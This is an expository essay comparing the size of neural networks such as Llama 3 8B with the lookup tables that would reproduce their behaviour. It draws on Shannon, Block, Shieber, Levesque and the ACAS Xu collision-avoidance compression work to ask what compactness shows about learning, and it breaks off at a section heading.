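# How compactly neural networks store what a lookup table would hold, and what this shows about what they have learned

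## How large are a language model and the lookup table for its behaviour?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by doing arithmetic with a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Engineers choose the form of the arithmetic, and an automatic process called training sets the parameters. The parameters stay fixed after training, so the network is a function in the mathematical sense, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

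Any function with a finite number of possible inputs can be written as a lookup table, which has one row per input and holds the output for that input. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, fits on a disk, but its lookup table would not fit in the universe. People have drawn many conclusions from this difference, mostly about whether a language model holds memorised answers or has learned something more general that produces them. Judging those conclusions requires knowing how big the difference is, which depends heavily on which table is meant.

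Suppose a program needs the product of two whole numbers between 1 and 100. As Yudkowsky's *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008) explains, the programmer can write a short procedure that works out each product when it is needed, or can compute all the products in advance and store them in a table, which takes 10,000 rows. For numbers up to 1,000, the table needs a million rows, but the procedure doesn't change. *What's the smallest possible LLM?* (Sloan, 2025) shows the same choice in code, with a stored list of the first ten squares next to a single line that multiplies a number by itself. Neither form is better in general, because the procedure uses less memory but takes longer at each use. Many early video-game programmers preferred tables for their speed.

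Tables for language grow much faster than tables for sums. The "Giant Lookup Table" in Yudkowsky's essay on consciousness goes back to the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that holds a conversation purely by looking up stored replies. Yudkowsky calculates that a table for conversations of twenty remarks, each ten words long, in a simplified English of 850 words, would need 850^200 entries, or about 7.6 × 10^585. Real language models have far larger vocabularies and take far longer inputs, so their tables would be even larger.

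### What goes in and what comes out

Llama 3 8B is a convenient model for the full calculation because its basic figures are public and its parameters can be downloaded. Meta released it in April 2024 (Meta, 2024). It is small by the standards of late 2026, so its lookup table is small by those standards too.

The model takes in text as tokens rather than letters. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, the vocabulary, and a separate program cuts the text into them first. Hugging Face's technical notes *Llama3* (2024) give the example of "hugging", which goes in as a single token if the vocabulary contains it, even where the usual rules for building tokens would have left it as "hug" and "ging". Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3*. Meta's Llama Team (2024) found in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* that tokens average 3.94 characters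 on a sample of English.

A language model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take as input at once. For Llama 3 8B, this is 8,192 tokens, or roughly 32,000 characters of English, about the length of a long magazine article.

The network outputs 128,256 probabilities, one for each token that might come next. To produce a reply, a program repeatedly runs the network, picks a token according to these probabilities and adds it to the end of the text. A table of next tokens is therefore enough to reproduce whole replies, with a lookup replacing each run of the network.

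Training starts from roughly random parameter values. The training program runs the network on a piece of real text, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that came next, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. Meta did this over more than 15 trillion tokens of public text. A second stage adjusts the same parameters so that the model follows instructions, and Meta's model card lists over 10 million human-annotated examples for this stage. The second stage changes the contents of many rows of the table but not the number of rows or parameters.

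Sizes here are in bits. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so n bits can distinguish 2^n cases. A token takes 17 bits to write down, because 16 bits can distinguish only 65,536 cases, too few for this vocabulary, and 17 can distinguish 131,072.

### The size of the full table

An input that fills the window consists of 8,192 tokens, and each can be any of 128,256. The number of such inputs is

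128,256^8,192 ≈ 2.4 × 10^41,845

because the base-10 logarithm of 128,256 is about 5.108, and 8,192 times that is 41,845.4. Printed in full, the number would take up about fourteen pages. The model also accepts shorter inputs, and a complete table needs rows for those as well, but all the shorter inputs together add less than one part in 100,000.

The table becomes larger than the network once inputs are two tokens long. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, the precision of Meta's original files, they take up 128 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes (GB). A table for inputs of one token, with one predicted token per row, would need about 270 kilobytes. For inputs of two tokens, it would need 16 billion rows and 35 GB, more than twice the size of the network. For three tokens, it would need 4.5 million GB. The model accepts inputs of up to 8,192 tokens.

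The first step inside the network is a small lookup. A block of 525 million parameters holds a row of 4,096 numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the network retrieves the row for every token in its input. This lookup treats each token separately, and the 32 successive layers after it compute everything that depends on how tokens combine.

The size of the table depends on what each row holds. If a row holds only the most probable next token, it takes 17 bits, and the whole table takes about 4 × 10^41,846 bits. If a row holds the full list of 128,256 probabilities at 16 bits each, it takes about 2 million bits, some 120,000 times as many, and the table takes about 5 × 10^41,851 bits. The size gap, which is the ratio of the bits in the table to the bits in the parameters, is about 3 × 10^41,835 with the short rows and 4 × 10^41,840 with the long ones.

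The number of rows is less precise than it looks, because a small change in vocabulary size changes it by a large factor. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* rounds the vocabulary to 128,000, an error of 0.2 per cent that makes the number of rows about 13 million times too small. The exponent falls only from 41,845 to 41,838, which is unlikely to affect any argument based on it.

The exponent is the length of the window multiplied by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so it does not depend on the number of parameters. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 8B, which kept the same vocabulary and about 8 billion parameters but had a window sixteen times as long. The exponent for its table is therefore also sixteen times as large, at about 669,500. The size gap between model and table mostly reflects the window length the designers chose, and is a poor guide to how much the network contains.

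*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 200 times as many as Llama 3 8B. NVIDIA's settings for the V4 series list 129,280 tokens and 1,048,576 positions, so the model's lookup table would have about 10^5,360,000 rows. That exponent is 128 times as large as the one for Llama 3 8B. Kimi followed in July 2026 with K3, a larger open model that has 2.8 trillion parameters and also a window of a million tokens.

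### Four different tables

The table described so far has a row for every string of tokens, and nearly all of those strings are gibberish. People who compare a language model to a lookup table often have a smaller table in mind. Because the sizes of these tables differ so much, they are compared below for Llama 3 8B, with one predicted token per row.

| What gets a row | Number of rows | Size compared with the 16 GB network |
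|---|---|---|
| Every string of 8,192 tokens | 2.4 × 10^41,845 | about 10^41,835 times larger |
| Every plausible English text of that length | about 10^9,700 | about 10^9,700 times larger |
| Every position in the training text | 15 trillion | about 2,000 times larger |
| Every input that anyone has tested | certainly under 10^20 | smaller, for any published test |

The estimate for plausible text rests on Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), which measured how much information a letter of English carries once the text before it is known. The measure is entropy, the average number of bits per letter that the most efficient code would need. For an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, the entropy is 4.76 bits per letter with no knowledge of the language. It falls to 4.03 bits when the frequency of each letter is known, to 3.32 with the frequencies of pairs, and to about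 3.1 with those of triples. No frequency tables existed for longer sequences, so Shannon used human subjects to estimate the entropy when more of the preceding text is known.

Shannon showed a subject the beginning of a passage, had them guess the next letter until they got it right, and recorded how many tries each letter took. In one run, the subject guessed 79 of 102 letters and spaces correctly on the first try. The main experiment used a hundred samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. When subjects could see the previous 100 letters, they guessed the next one on the first try 80 times in 100.

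From these counts Shannon derived limits on the entropy. Let q₁ be the share of letters that took one guess, q₂ the share that took two, and so on up to q₂₇. For an ideal guesser, the entropy F then satisfies

Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ F ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

The right-hand side is the entropy of the list of guess numbers. It is an upper limit because a copy of the guesser can recover the text from that list, so the text cannot contain more information than the list. The left-hand side is the lowest entropy consistent with those shares. Both sides are zero if the first guess is always right, and 4.76 if all 27 guess numbers are equally common. With 100 letters of context, the limits were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, which Shannon summarised as on the order of one bit per letter.

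A source that produces H bits per character has a real chance of producing only about 2^(HN) different texts of N characters. A full context window for Llama 3 8B holds about 32,300 characters of English, so at one bit per character there are about 2^32,300 such texts, or 10^9,700. (Rounding to four characters per token gives 10^9,900.) So roughly one in 10^32,000 of the strings in the full table is plausible English.

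This number is rough, since Shannon's two limits alone allow anything from 10^5,800 to 10^12,600. His human guessers were not ideal, though by his rough calculations the lower limit still holds. They saw at most 100 letters, and Shannon expected English to be more predictable to someone who takes in whole paragraphs and chapters, which would lower the count. Capitals, punctuation, computer code and other languages, which his alphabet left out, would raise it. Throwing out all the gibberish removes three quarters of the exponent, but neither that nor any plausible correction to the count makes the table small enough to store physically.

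The table for the training text is far smaller than the table for the model's full behaviour. Each position in the text supplies one row, with the preceding tokens as the input and the next token as the output. That makes 15 trillion rows, or slightly fewer if some inputs repeat. The outputs, written in order, are the text itself, and at 17 bits a token they take up about 32 terabytes (TB), or a shelf of ordinary hard disks. This is about 2,000 times the size of the network. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the text is only about 80 times larger than the network. DeepSeek-AI trained the model on 33 trillion tokens, about 70 TB, and it is an 865 GB download according to *DeepSeek V4* (Willison, 2026). From the first model to the second, the ratio of training text to network fell by a factor of about 25, while the gap between the network and the full table grew enormously.

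People easily confuse the full table with the training table. Sloan describes the largest possible language model for a given body of text as a table that records the correct next character for every possible input, and estimates that it would have 65,000^200,000 rows for a vocabulary of 65,000 and a window of 200,000 tokens. The arithmetic is right, but a body of text supplies a correct next token only for the inputs that occur in it, at most one per position. For practically every other row, no correct answer is recorded anywhere, and the full table holds whatever the network outputs, sensible or not.

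The last of the four tables is tiny. Before releasing Llama 3, Meta had people judge the larger 70B model on 1,800 prompts across twelve kinds of use, such as coding, summarising and asking for advice. It hid the prompts from its modelling teams so that they couldn't tune the model to them. Meta's model card also lists the 8B model's scores on public benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, including eleven benchmarks for the version without instruction training. Everyday use has covered far more inputs, but still few compared with the other tables. If eight billion people had each typed a prompt every second for a century, they would have covered about 2.5 × 10^19 rows.

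### Three things that "compression" can mean

Writers often describe a language model as a compressed version of something, and there are at least three somethings.

In one sense, the parameters are a compressed form of the full lookup table for the model's behaviour. The compression is perfect because the table consists of the network's own outputs, so running the network on any input gives exactly the row for that input. Training produced the parameters from the 15 trillion positions in the text, not by compressing an existing table.

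Data can also be compressed, as when a zip file stores a long text in a shorter file from which the text can be recovered exactly. Shannon's guessing game shows how prediction makes this possible. In a simpler version of the game, the subject had one guess per letter and got 89 out of 129 right. Shannon then replaced every correctly guessed letter with a dash to produce what he called the reduced text. An identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses at the same points, could restore the whole passage from it, keeping their own guess wherever there was a dash and using the printed letter everywhere else. To do without the twin, Shannon suggested asking the subject in advance for a guess after every possible sequence of N letters. The answers would form a lookup table, with about 10^143 rows for sequences of 100 letters.

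A language model can replace the twin without needing a table. Sender and receiver each keep a copy of the network, and the sender transmits only the information needed to correct its predictions. A token with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits, so a token to which the network gives a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token at one in a thousand takes about ten. Better predictions therefore make the file shorter. But the receiver needs the corrections as well as the network, and for a large body of text the corrections are much larger. If Llama 3 8B could predict its training text at Shannon's rate of one bit per character, the corrections would still come to about 7 TB, some 460 times the size of the network. So the parameters are not a zip file of the training text in the strict sense, because the whole text can't be recovered from them alone.

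The third is the compression of the weights themselves, called quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small number of values. According to Hugging Face, Llama 3 8B needs about 16 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter and about 7 GB at 4 bits. DeepSeek-AI built quantisation into the training of DeepSeek-V4. The great majority of that model's parameters belong to "experts", blocks of which only a few are active for any one token, and most of these parameters are in a 4-bit format. Willison's figure of 865 GB for 1.6 trillion parameters works out at about 4.3 bits each. Models still work after such rounding, which suggests that they hold less than 16 bits per parameter, and measurements of how much training text a network can store give only a few bits per parameter. Rounding changes the outputs a little, whereas a text can be recovered exactly from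 a compressed file. The 4-bit copy of a model is therefore a different function, and its lookup table has just as many rows but slightly different probabilities.

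## What does the difference in size prove?

The difference in size does not show that a language model has learned the structure of its subject, because functions that involve no learning have differences just as large. The argument that it does usually has four steps: a complete table of the model's behaviour cannot exist, so the network is not a table, so it must use the same parameters for many different inputs, and it can do that only because it has learned the structure of its subject. The first and third steps are well supported, but the second needs some correction.

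### No physical store could hold the table

The argument grew out of a dispute about how to test for intelligence. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and with a person. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued that a machine could pass without being intelligent at all.

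Block starts from the finite set of all strings of sentences that someone could type in an hour. A large team of programmers keeps the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, and the machine stores these on tape. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine randomly picks a string that begins with A and types out its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine picks a string that begins with A, B and C and types out its fourth sentence. A more compact version stores a branching tree, with one prepared reply to each thing the judge could type at each point. Both machines reply sensibly to anything, and both, in Block's view, have "the intelligence of a toaster". Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy had sketched the same idea in 1956, as Shieber (2007) notes in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*.

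Block quotes an estimate of 10^1,500 strings for an hour's test, assuming 100 sentences, each drawn from 10^15 meaningful ones. He did not see this number as a problem, because he was attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means, and a counterexample to such a claim only has to be conceivable. He also thought the machine might be physically possible, because matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, and a tape the size of a human head could then hold any amount of information.

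McDermott (2013) gives a far larger estimate in the later paper *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. McDermott limits the judge to messages of 500 characters, made up of 10,000 common words and a few invented ones. That allows about 3.3 × 10^367 different messages at a single point in the conversation. For fifty exchanges, McDermott gives a tree of about 10^17,500 branching points, although 10^367 to the fiftieth power is 10^18,350.

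A language model is a physical object, so it can be a lookup table only if such a table is physically possible as well as conceivable. In 2007, Shieber calculated how long a conversation a memorising machine could cover if it used the whole universe as its memory. The calculation assumes one bit for each cube with sides of about 10^-35 metres, the Planck length, because storing anything at a finer scale would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. The universe would then hold fewer than 10^200 bits. Each further bit of conversation doubles the number of possible conversations, so the table runs out of room after log₂ 10^200 bits, or roughly 670. At Shannon's rate of one bit per character, that is about 134 words, which take less than a minute to say aloud.

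Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, adds the speed of light. The longest test that a memorising machine can pass, in seconds, is

t = log₂(αr³) / β

where r is the radius of its store in light-seconds, α is the number of bits that fit in a sphere one light-second in radius, and β is the information rate of speech, about 16.7 bits per second. A store as large as the universe gives 36.6 seconds. But most of that store is useless, because a signal from its outer parts would take billions of years to arrive. If signals from the edge have to reach the centre before the test is over, r can be no larger than t, and solving the equation with the two equal gives about 27 seconds. The age of the universe then drops out of the calculation.

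Work on quantum gravity suggests a stricter limit, under which the information a region can hold depends on its surface area, not its volume. That brings the figure down to 18 seconds. For a store one mile in radius holding a terabit per cubic centimetre, the figure is 5.6 seconds. Shieber's blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) gives the result as "no more than a few seconds", which fits only this last store.

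These results depend little on the physics, because the length of conversation a table can cover grows only with the logarithm of the available storage. A universe ten times as old would add 0.6 seconds of conversation. If the universe could hold 10^1,200 bits, a thousand orders of magnitude more than Shieber allowed, the table would still cover only about 800 words. Shieber argues that the surface-area limit on storage would apply even if matter were infinitely divisible.

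The same calculation gives an even shorter maximum input length for Llama 3 8B, because its table has rows for gibberish as well as for sensible text. At one bit per Planck-sized cube, the universe could store a next token for every input of up to 35 tokens. Under the surface-area limit, which allows about 10^120 bits, the maximum falls to 23 tokens, or one sentence. The model accepts up to 8,192 tokens, so the full table cannot exist, and it is hard to imagine a discovery in physics that would change this.

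### What a small program can't be

Llama 3 8B has 128 billion bits of parameters and gives an output for each of its 10^41,845 inputs, so it can't contain a separate row for each. Given only the difference in size, it could still contain a smaller table of answers to the inputs people are likely to try, and produce nonsense for the rest. How many correct answers would it take to rule that out?

The online essay *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* derives a number. Suppose a tester has tried N inputs and the program was right every time. A table that did this would hold 2N entries, namely N inputs and N outputs. A programmer can shorten it by replacing each entry with a code word, as long as nobody could read a string of code words in two ways. If the i-th distinct entry occurs nᵢ times and has a code word of lᵢ bits, the table takes up

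L = Σ nᵢlᵢ

bits. A theorem about codes, the Kraft–McMillan inequality, says that the lengths of the code words in any such code satisfy

Σ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1

This works like a budget. A one-bit code word uses up half of it, a two-bit code word a quarter, and so on, so only a few entries can have short ones. The best use of the budget is to give the shortest code words to the most frequent entries. Minimising L under this constraint gives 2^(−lᵢ) = nᵢ/2N, so each code word has log₂(2N/nᵢ) bits and the smallest possible table has

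L = Σ nᵢ log₂(2N/nᵢ)

If all the inputs and outputs are different, every nᵢ is 1, and L is 2N log₂ 2N.

A program has a fixed length, while L grows with every input the tester tries, so enough correct answers will rule out a table for any given program. For a program the size of Llama 3 8B, L reaches the program's length at about 2 billion inputs with 2 billion different outputs. Slightly fewer would be enough in practice, because L leaves out the instructions for turning code words back into text and for searching the table.

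The weak point in the derivation is the assumption that a table stores its inputs. An ordinary multiplication table in a computer's memory stores only the products, because the program works out each product's position from the two numbers. A reader commenting on the essay took this further by describing a program that applies a hash function, a quick calculation that scrambles any input into a row number, and then prints whatever is in that row. Such a program has an output for every possible input, however small its table is. The essay's author agreed that if the aim is to exclude tables used at any point in a program, the number of different outputs sets the limit. K different outputs need roughly K log₂ K bits.

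Llama 3 8B's next token can take only 128,256 values, so a table of all its different outputs is tiny. A small table could be enough even if we count whole replies as outputs, because a program could consult it once per token and join the entries into any number of different replies. We therefore can't tell from size alone whether Llama 3 8B is anything more than a scrambling step followed by a table lookup.

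Such a program would almost always be wrong, though. A hash function's output doesn't depend on what an input means, so unrelated inputs land on the same row and get the same output, which is right for all of them only by luck. A table can be right on far more inputs than it has rows only if the step before it groups inputs that have the same answer. The essay gives the example of squaring the last digit of a number. A program can calculate the last digit and then look up its square in a table with ten rows. This program is right for every whole number, but the step that finds the last digit has already captured something about the function.

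So the claim that the network is not a table has to be weakened. A program may contain tables, but if it is small and gives correct and varied answers to a very large number of inputs, some part of it must sort those inputs by a property that matters to the answer.

### The room that adds

Addition is an example of that sorting. Levesque's *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) uses it to argue against a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following the instructions in a book, and concluded that the man could memorise the whole book and still not understand Chinese. Levesque objects that this depends on the book. Memorising some kinds of book would teach a person Chinese, and perhaps only those kinds could be used to answer the messages.

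Nobody knows what a book for Chinese would look like, so Levesque changes the task to addition. A person who can't add sits in a room and receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. The person uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and so on until the last number leads to the printed sum. Everyone would agree that this person isn't adding. But Book A would need 10^200 entries, and Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100, so the book couldn't exist, even though the problem fits on one sheet of paper.

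Book B is a pamphlet with four procedures:

1. The first looks up two digits in a grid of ten rows and ten columns and returns the two-digit number printed there.
2. The second combines one digit with a three-digit number by using the grid three times.
3. The third runs through a column of twenty digits and applies the second procedure to each in turn, keeping a running total.
4. The fourth applies the third to each of the ten columns from right to left, writes down the last digit of each result and carries the rest.

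To combine 7 with 085, for instance, the person looks up 7 and 5 and finds 12. They keep the 2, look up 1 and 8 to get 09, keep the 9, and look up 0 and 0 to get 00. The answer is 092, and the person can get it without knowing that any of this has to do with numbers.

A complete sum has ten columns of twenty digits, and each digit takes three lookups in a grid of 100 entries, for a total of 600 lookups. So Book B is also partly a lookup table. It can be so small because it uses the same 100 entries for all 10^200 lists, whereas each entry in Book A serves a single list. Levesque argues that someone who memorises Book B has learned to add, whether or not they realise it.

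Language models share their parameters across inputs in this way. In Llama 3 8B, all the parameters outside the initial token lookup, roughly 7.5 billion, are used in the calculation for every input. This follows from the model's architecture, so it was already true before training began. That is a reason to doubt any argument that infers learning from shared parameters.

### Four functions with a large size gap and little or no learning

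The last step of the argument is that a network this compact must have learned the structure of its subject. This doesn't follow, because several kinds of function are just as compact but don't capture that structure.

Before training, a network's parameters are random numbers and its predictions are no better than chance. Yet it has as many parameters and accepts the same inputs as the trained network, so the size gap is exactly the same. Engineers normally produce the starting parameters with a random number generator, so some kilobytes of code, together with the number that started the generator, are enough to recreate all 8 billion. The shortest description anyone has of the trained network may be several gigabytes long, so the network becomes less compact as it learns.

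A pseudorandom function is a short program with a secret key that turns each input into an output that looks random. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, describes the closely related pseudorandom generator, which expands a short random seed into a long string in which no efficient algorithm can find any regularity. He notes that nobody had proved such generators exist, but that modern cryptography relies on the belief that some of the candidates work. A programmer could use a pseudorandom function to assign a token to each of the 10^41,845 possible inputs. The full table would contain no pattern that anyone could feasibly detect, and the program would fit in a few kilobytes.

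A constant function is even more compact. Levesque mentions a speaker who answers everything with "I love the Yankees!" and so passes for a fanatical baseball fan. Similarly, a program that predicts "the" after every text has an output for every input and takes about one line of code. It is also occasionally right, which makes it a better predictor of English than the pseudorandom function.

The remaining case is an n-gram model, which predicts the next token by counting which tokens followed each short sequence in a body of text. Suppose it uses sequences of up to five tokens. Given a long input, it uses only the last few tokens and looks up what usually followed them. If it has no record of that sequence, it drops the earliest token and tries again. If no shorter sequence matches, it outputs the most common token overall. It therefore has an output for all 10^41,845 inputs. A model built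 from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would contain at most 75 trillion sequences, which would take very roughly 10^16 bits to store.

If each row holds one predicted token, the full tables of all these functions are the same size, and only the lengths of the functions' descriptions differ.

| Function | Bits needed to write it down | Size gap | Predictions on new English text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B after training | 1.3 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^41,835 | good |
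| The same network before training | 1.3 × 10^11, or about 10^5 as a program | 3 × 10^41,835, or about 10^41,841 | no better than chance |
| Pseudorandom function | about 10^5 | about 10^41,841 | no better than chance |
| Always "the" | about 10^3 | about 10^43 × 10^41,800 | right only where "the" comes next |
| n-gram model, up to five tokens | about 10^16 | about 10^41,830 | fair |

The constant function has the largest gap, about 10^41,843, and the two functions that predict text at all well have the smallest, so ranking these functions by size gap would put the most useless ones first. The n-gram model is the most instructive, because it is a lookup table with a rule for ignoring most of the input. It has learned something, since even the frequencies of short letter sequences made English noticeably more predictable in Shannon's measurements. But it has learned only facts about neighbouring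 tokens, and its vast size gap comes from the rule that ignores the rest of the input.

### What accuracy on new inputs adds

Llama 3 8B has the same number of parameters and the same size gap before and after training. Only its accuracy changes, so any evidence of learning has to come from its accuracy. The network's size then helps show what kind of learning took place. A small program that is accurate on inputs outside its training data can't be relying on stored answers, so it must be using some regularity that connects the inputs to their answers. Showing this takes both accuracy and small size, since Block's machine is accurate but has no limit on its size, and the constant function is small but inaccurate.

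Far fewer than 2 billion tests can establish this if the tester draws the inputs at random. Shieber compares it to throwing darts blindly at a black board with a red patch of unknown size. If 75 of 100 darts land in the red, the patch probably covers more than half the board. Similarly, a program that is right on fewer than half of all possible inputs has a chance of less than e^(−k/16) of scoring above 75 per cent on k random ones. That bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 inputs and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

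A thousand random lists would therefore show whether the person in Levesque's room is looking up finished sums. A book with 10^20 stored sums, about the most anyone could build when Levesque was writing, would have a 10^-180 chance of containing the answer to a random list, so a person who gets 750 out of 1,000 right is not looking up the answers.

This reasoning is sound, but it is harder to apply to a language model than to addition. A random row of the full table is gibberish and has no correct answer, so the tester has to pick a narrower population, such as exam questions or newspaper articles, and the result holds only for that population. The test questions also have to be absent from the training text, because otherwise a fairly small store of answers could pass.

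Even a perfect score doesn't show which regularity the program uses. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* points out that a program may match the intended function on every tested input and differ from it elsewhere. For example, a faulty copy of Book B might go wrong whenever all twenty numbers begin with a zero. Only one random list in 10^20 has this property, so no feasible number of random tests would reveal the fault, but a person adding up small bills would run into it at once. Even for a small and accurate program, it is therefore too strong to say that it has learned the structure of its subject. The evidence shows that it has learned some structure that is good enough for inputs drawn the same way as the tests.

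### Does compactness bear on intelligence?

Block meant his machine to show that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour. He gives the example of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games are no evidence that Jones has any talent. Block thinks the machine is similar because its clever remarks are its programmers' remarks.

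An obvious reply is to define a system as intelligent only if it responds sensibly without needing storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shieber defends a version of this. If no table can cover even a minute of conversation, then a machine that passes a series of longer tests is almost certainly not a table. Shieber concludes that this defeats Block's argument against the Turing Test, but that some other argument against the test might still succeed.

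Block had already considered the amendment and disliked it. He points out that it concedes his main claim by making intelligence depend partly on what goes on inside the system. He also thinks it draws the wrong distinction. Human thinking may use methods that grow exponentially and work only because human conversations are short, and some systems that avoid exponential growth may not be intelligent. Block imagines a computer that predicts a person's replies by calculating the paths of all the particles in their body. It needs no giant table and can run for a decade as easily as for an hour, yet Block suggests that it is only calculating paths, not thinking. This example is much less convincing than the table, and by Shieber's account Block later said that the passage went too far.

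McDermott rejects the premise, accepted by most of the others, that the table obviously lacks intelligence. Suppose an ordinary program models Aunt Bertha's mind and is as intelligent as she is. It works in a loop, reading a message, updating its memory and replying. Compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, often "unroll" a loop to make it faster, by writing out its steps several times in a row. An hour's test allows only a finite number of conversations, so a compiler with unlimited space could unroll the entire program into a gigantic list of conditions and replies, which is Block's table. The behaviour stays the same at every stage, and McDermott finds no plausible point at which the intelligence could have disappeared. He concludes that nobody can dismiss the table out of hand.

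This argument has two problems. First, the lack of a sharp boundary doesn't show that the two ends are alike, any more than it shows that a heap of sand is the same as a single grain. Second, to fill in the replies, the compiler has to work out what the original program would say in every possible conversation, which amounts to running it on all of them. McDermott rules out a table that a team of actors filled in by imagining Aunt Bertha's replies, because, he says, the judge would really be talking to the actors after a delay. It isn't clear why a table filled in by an intelligent program should be any different. Still, the argument weakens the intuition about toasters, because the only known sources of a table that could match a person for an hour are minds or something that does the same work.

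Aaronson uses the table to make a more modest point, that no theorem about what computers can compute in principle will show that they can't pass the Turing Test. People exchange a limited number of bits before they judge each other to be conscious (he generously allows 10^20), so a finite table could reproduce any such exchange. A sceptic would have to claim that passing takes an impractical amount of time or memory, for instance because no program is much more efficient than the table. Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for that claim in 2011, and language models are now strong evidence against it. Llama 3 8B can keep up a sensible conversation for thousands of words, and its 16 gigabytes of weights don't grow as the conversation gets longer.

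Aaronson reports a reply that critics have made to Searle. They argue that a giant lookup table may understand nothing, but if a compact program passed the Turing test, we could explain its compactness only by supposing that it contains representations of abstract concepts and abilities to learn and reason. Aaronson finds this argument extremely interesting because it would make the difference between polynomial and exponential growth relevant to deciding what has a mind, but he is reluctant to take a side.

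The four functions above show why compactness alone can't prove so much. A pseudorandom function is far smaller than any language model and contains no concepts. The critics' reply is more plausible for a program that is both compact and good at conversation, but even then it is an inference to the best explanation, and the n-gram model shows that simpler explanations can account for part of the performance. Researchers can also directly investigate what such a program contains by studying the calculations that its parameters carry out.

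## What happens when a network replaces a table that exists?

In a few cases, engineers have computed a complete table and then trained a network to replace it, or used the table to check a network's answers. They can then count the network's errors row by row, which nobody can do for a language model.

The best-documented case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they are no longer separated in altitude, and the system's previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict" (do nothing) and left or right turns at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

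The designers computed a score for every advisory in every situation by dynamic programming. The score Q of advisory a in situation s satisfies

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Here R is the immediate reward, which is strongly negative for a near collision and slightly negative for a disruptive alert. P is the probability that s turns into s′ a moment later, and the sum runs over all s′. We take the maximum because we assume the best advisory a′ is chosen from then on. A program can therefore work backwards from the end of an encounter, where the scores are known.

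*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the resulting table took up hundreds of gigabytes. The designers shrank it by a factor of 180, mostly by dropping rows where the scores changed smoothly. That left 120 million rows of five scores each, which still took up over 2 GB, but the computers on existing aircraft had perhaps 120 MB available. Each row holds all five scores because the sensors are imperfect, so the system considers several weighted guesses about the true situation and picks the advisory with the best total score across them.

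### Training networks on the table

Simple methods compressed the table badly. A linear formula had a typical error about as large as the spread of the scores. Decision trees of up to 100 MB gave a different best advisory from the table's in more than 6 per cent of rows. A network with six hidden layers and 600,000 parameters reduced this to 2 per cent and took up 2.4 MB, a thousandth of the table's size.

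A network trained the usual way, by penalising the squared error in each score, reproduced the table's turn advisories only 72 to 74 per cent of the time. The best two scores in a row of the table are often close, so a small error can swap them. Julian and colleagues therefore made the penalty heavier when the network scored the best advisory too low or any other advisory too high, so that the remaining errors tended to leave the choice unchanged. Agreement on turns rose to between 90 and 94 per cent.

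*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the work, reports that the network's best advisory differed from the table's in 2.07 per cent of rows, but the order of the top two differed in 23.83 per cent. This matters because the system adjusts the scores before choosing an advisory, for instance to stop a strong alert from ending too early. The asymmetric penalty had widened the gap between the network's top two scores, so adjustments that would have changed the table's choice often left the network's unchanged.

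The single network was 50 times slower than a lookup. Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has about 11,000 parameters, and only one runs at a time, which made the system slightly faster than the table. They tested the single network on 1.5 million simulated encounters. They tested the later versions on 10 million, comparing them with a revised table.

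| Version | Near collisions per 10,000 encounters | Alerts | Reversed advisories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 1.55 | 55.5% | 0.74% |
| Single network | 1.27 | 53.1% | 0.69% |
| Revised table | 1.47 | 67.1% | 2.70% |
| 45 networks, first attempt | 1.85 | 56.7% | 4.75% |
| 45 networks, final version | 1.45 | 65.1% | 3.14% |

Two changes fixed the 45 networks. The revised table penalized ending alerts too early, which caused a sharp jump in the scores, and the networks reproduced that jump poorly. A short formula could calculate the penalty exactly, so Julian and colleagues removed it from the training data and added it back to the networks' outputs. They also trained the networks to make the same choice as the table after the usual adjustments. The final networks had only about 20 fewer near collisions than the table in 10 million encounters, so it is safer to say that they matched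 it.

### Where the errors are

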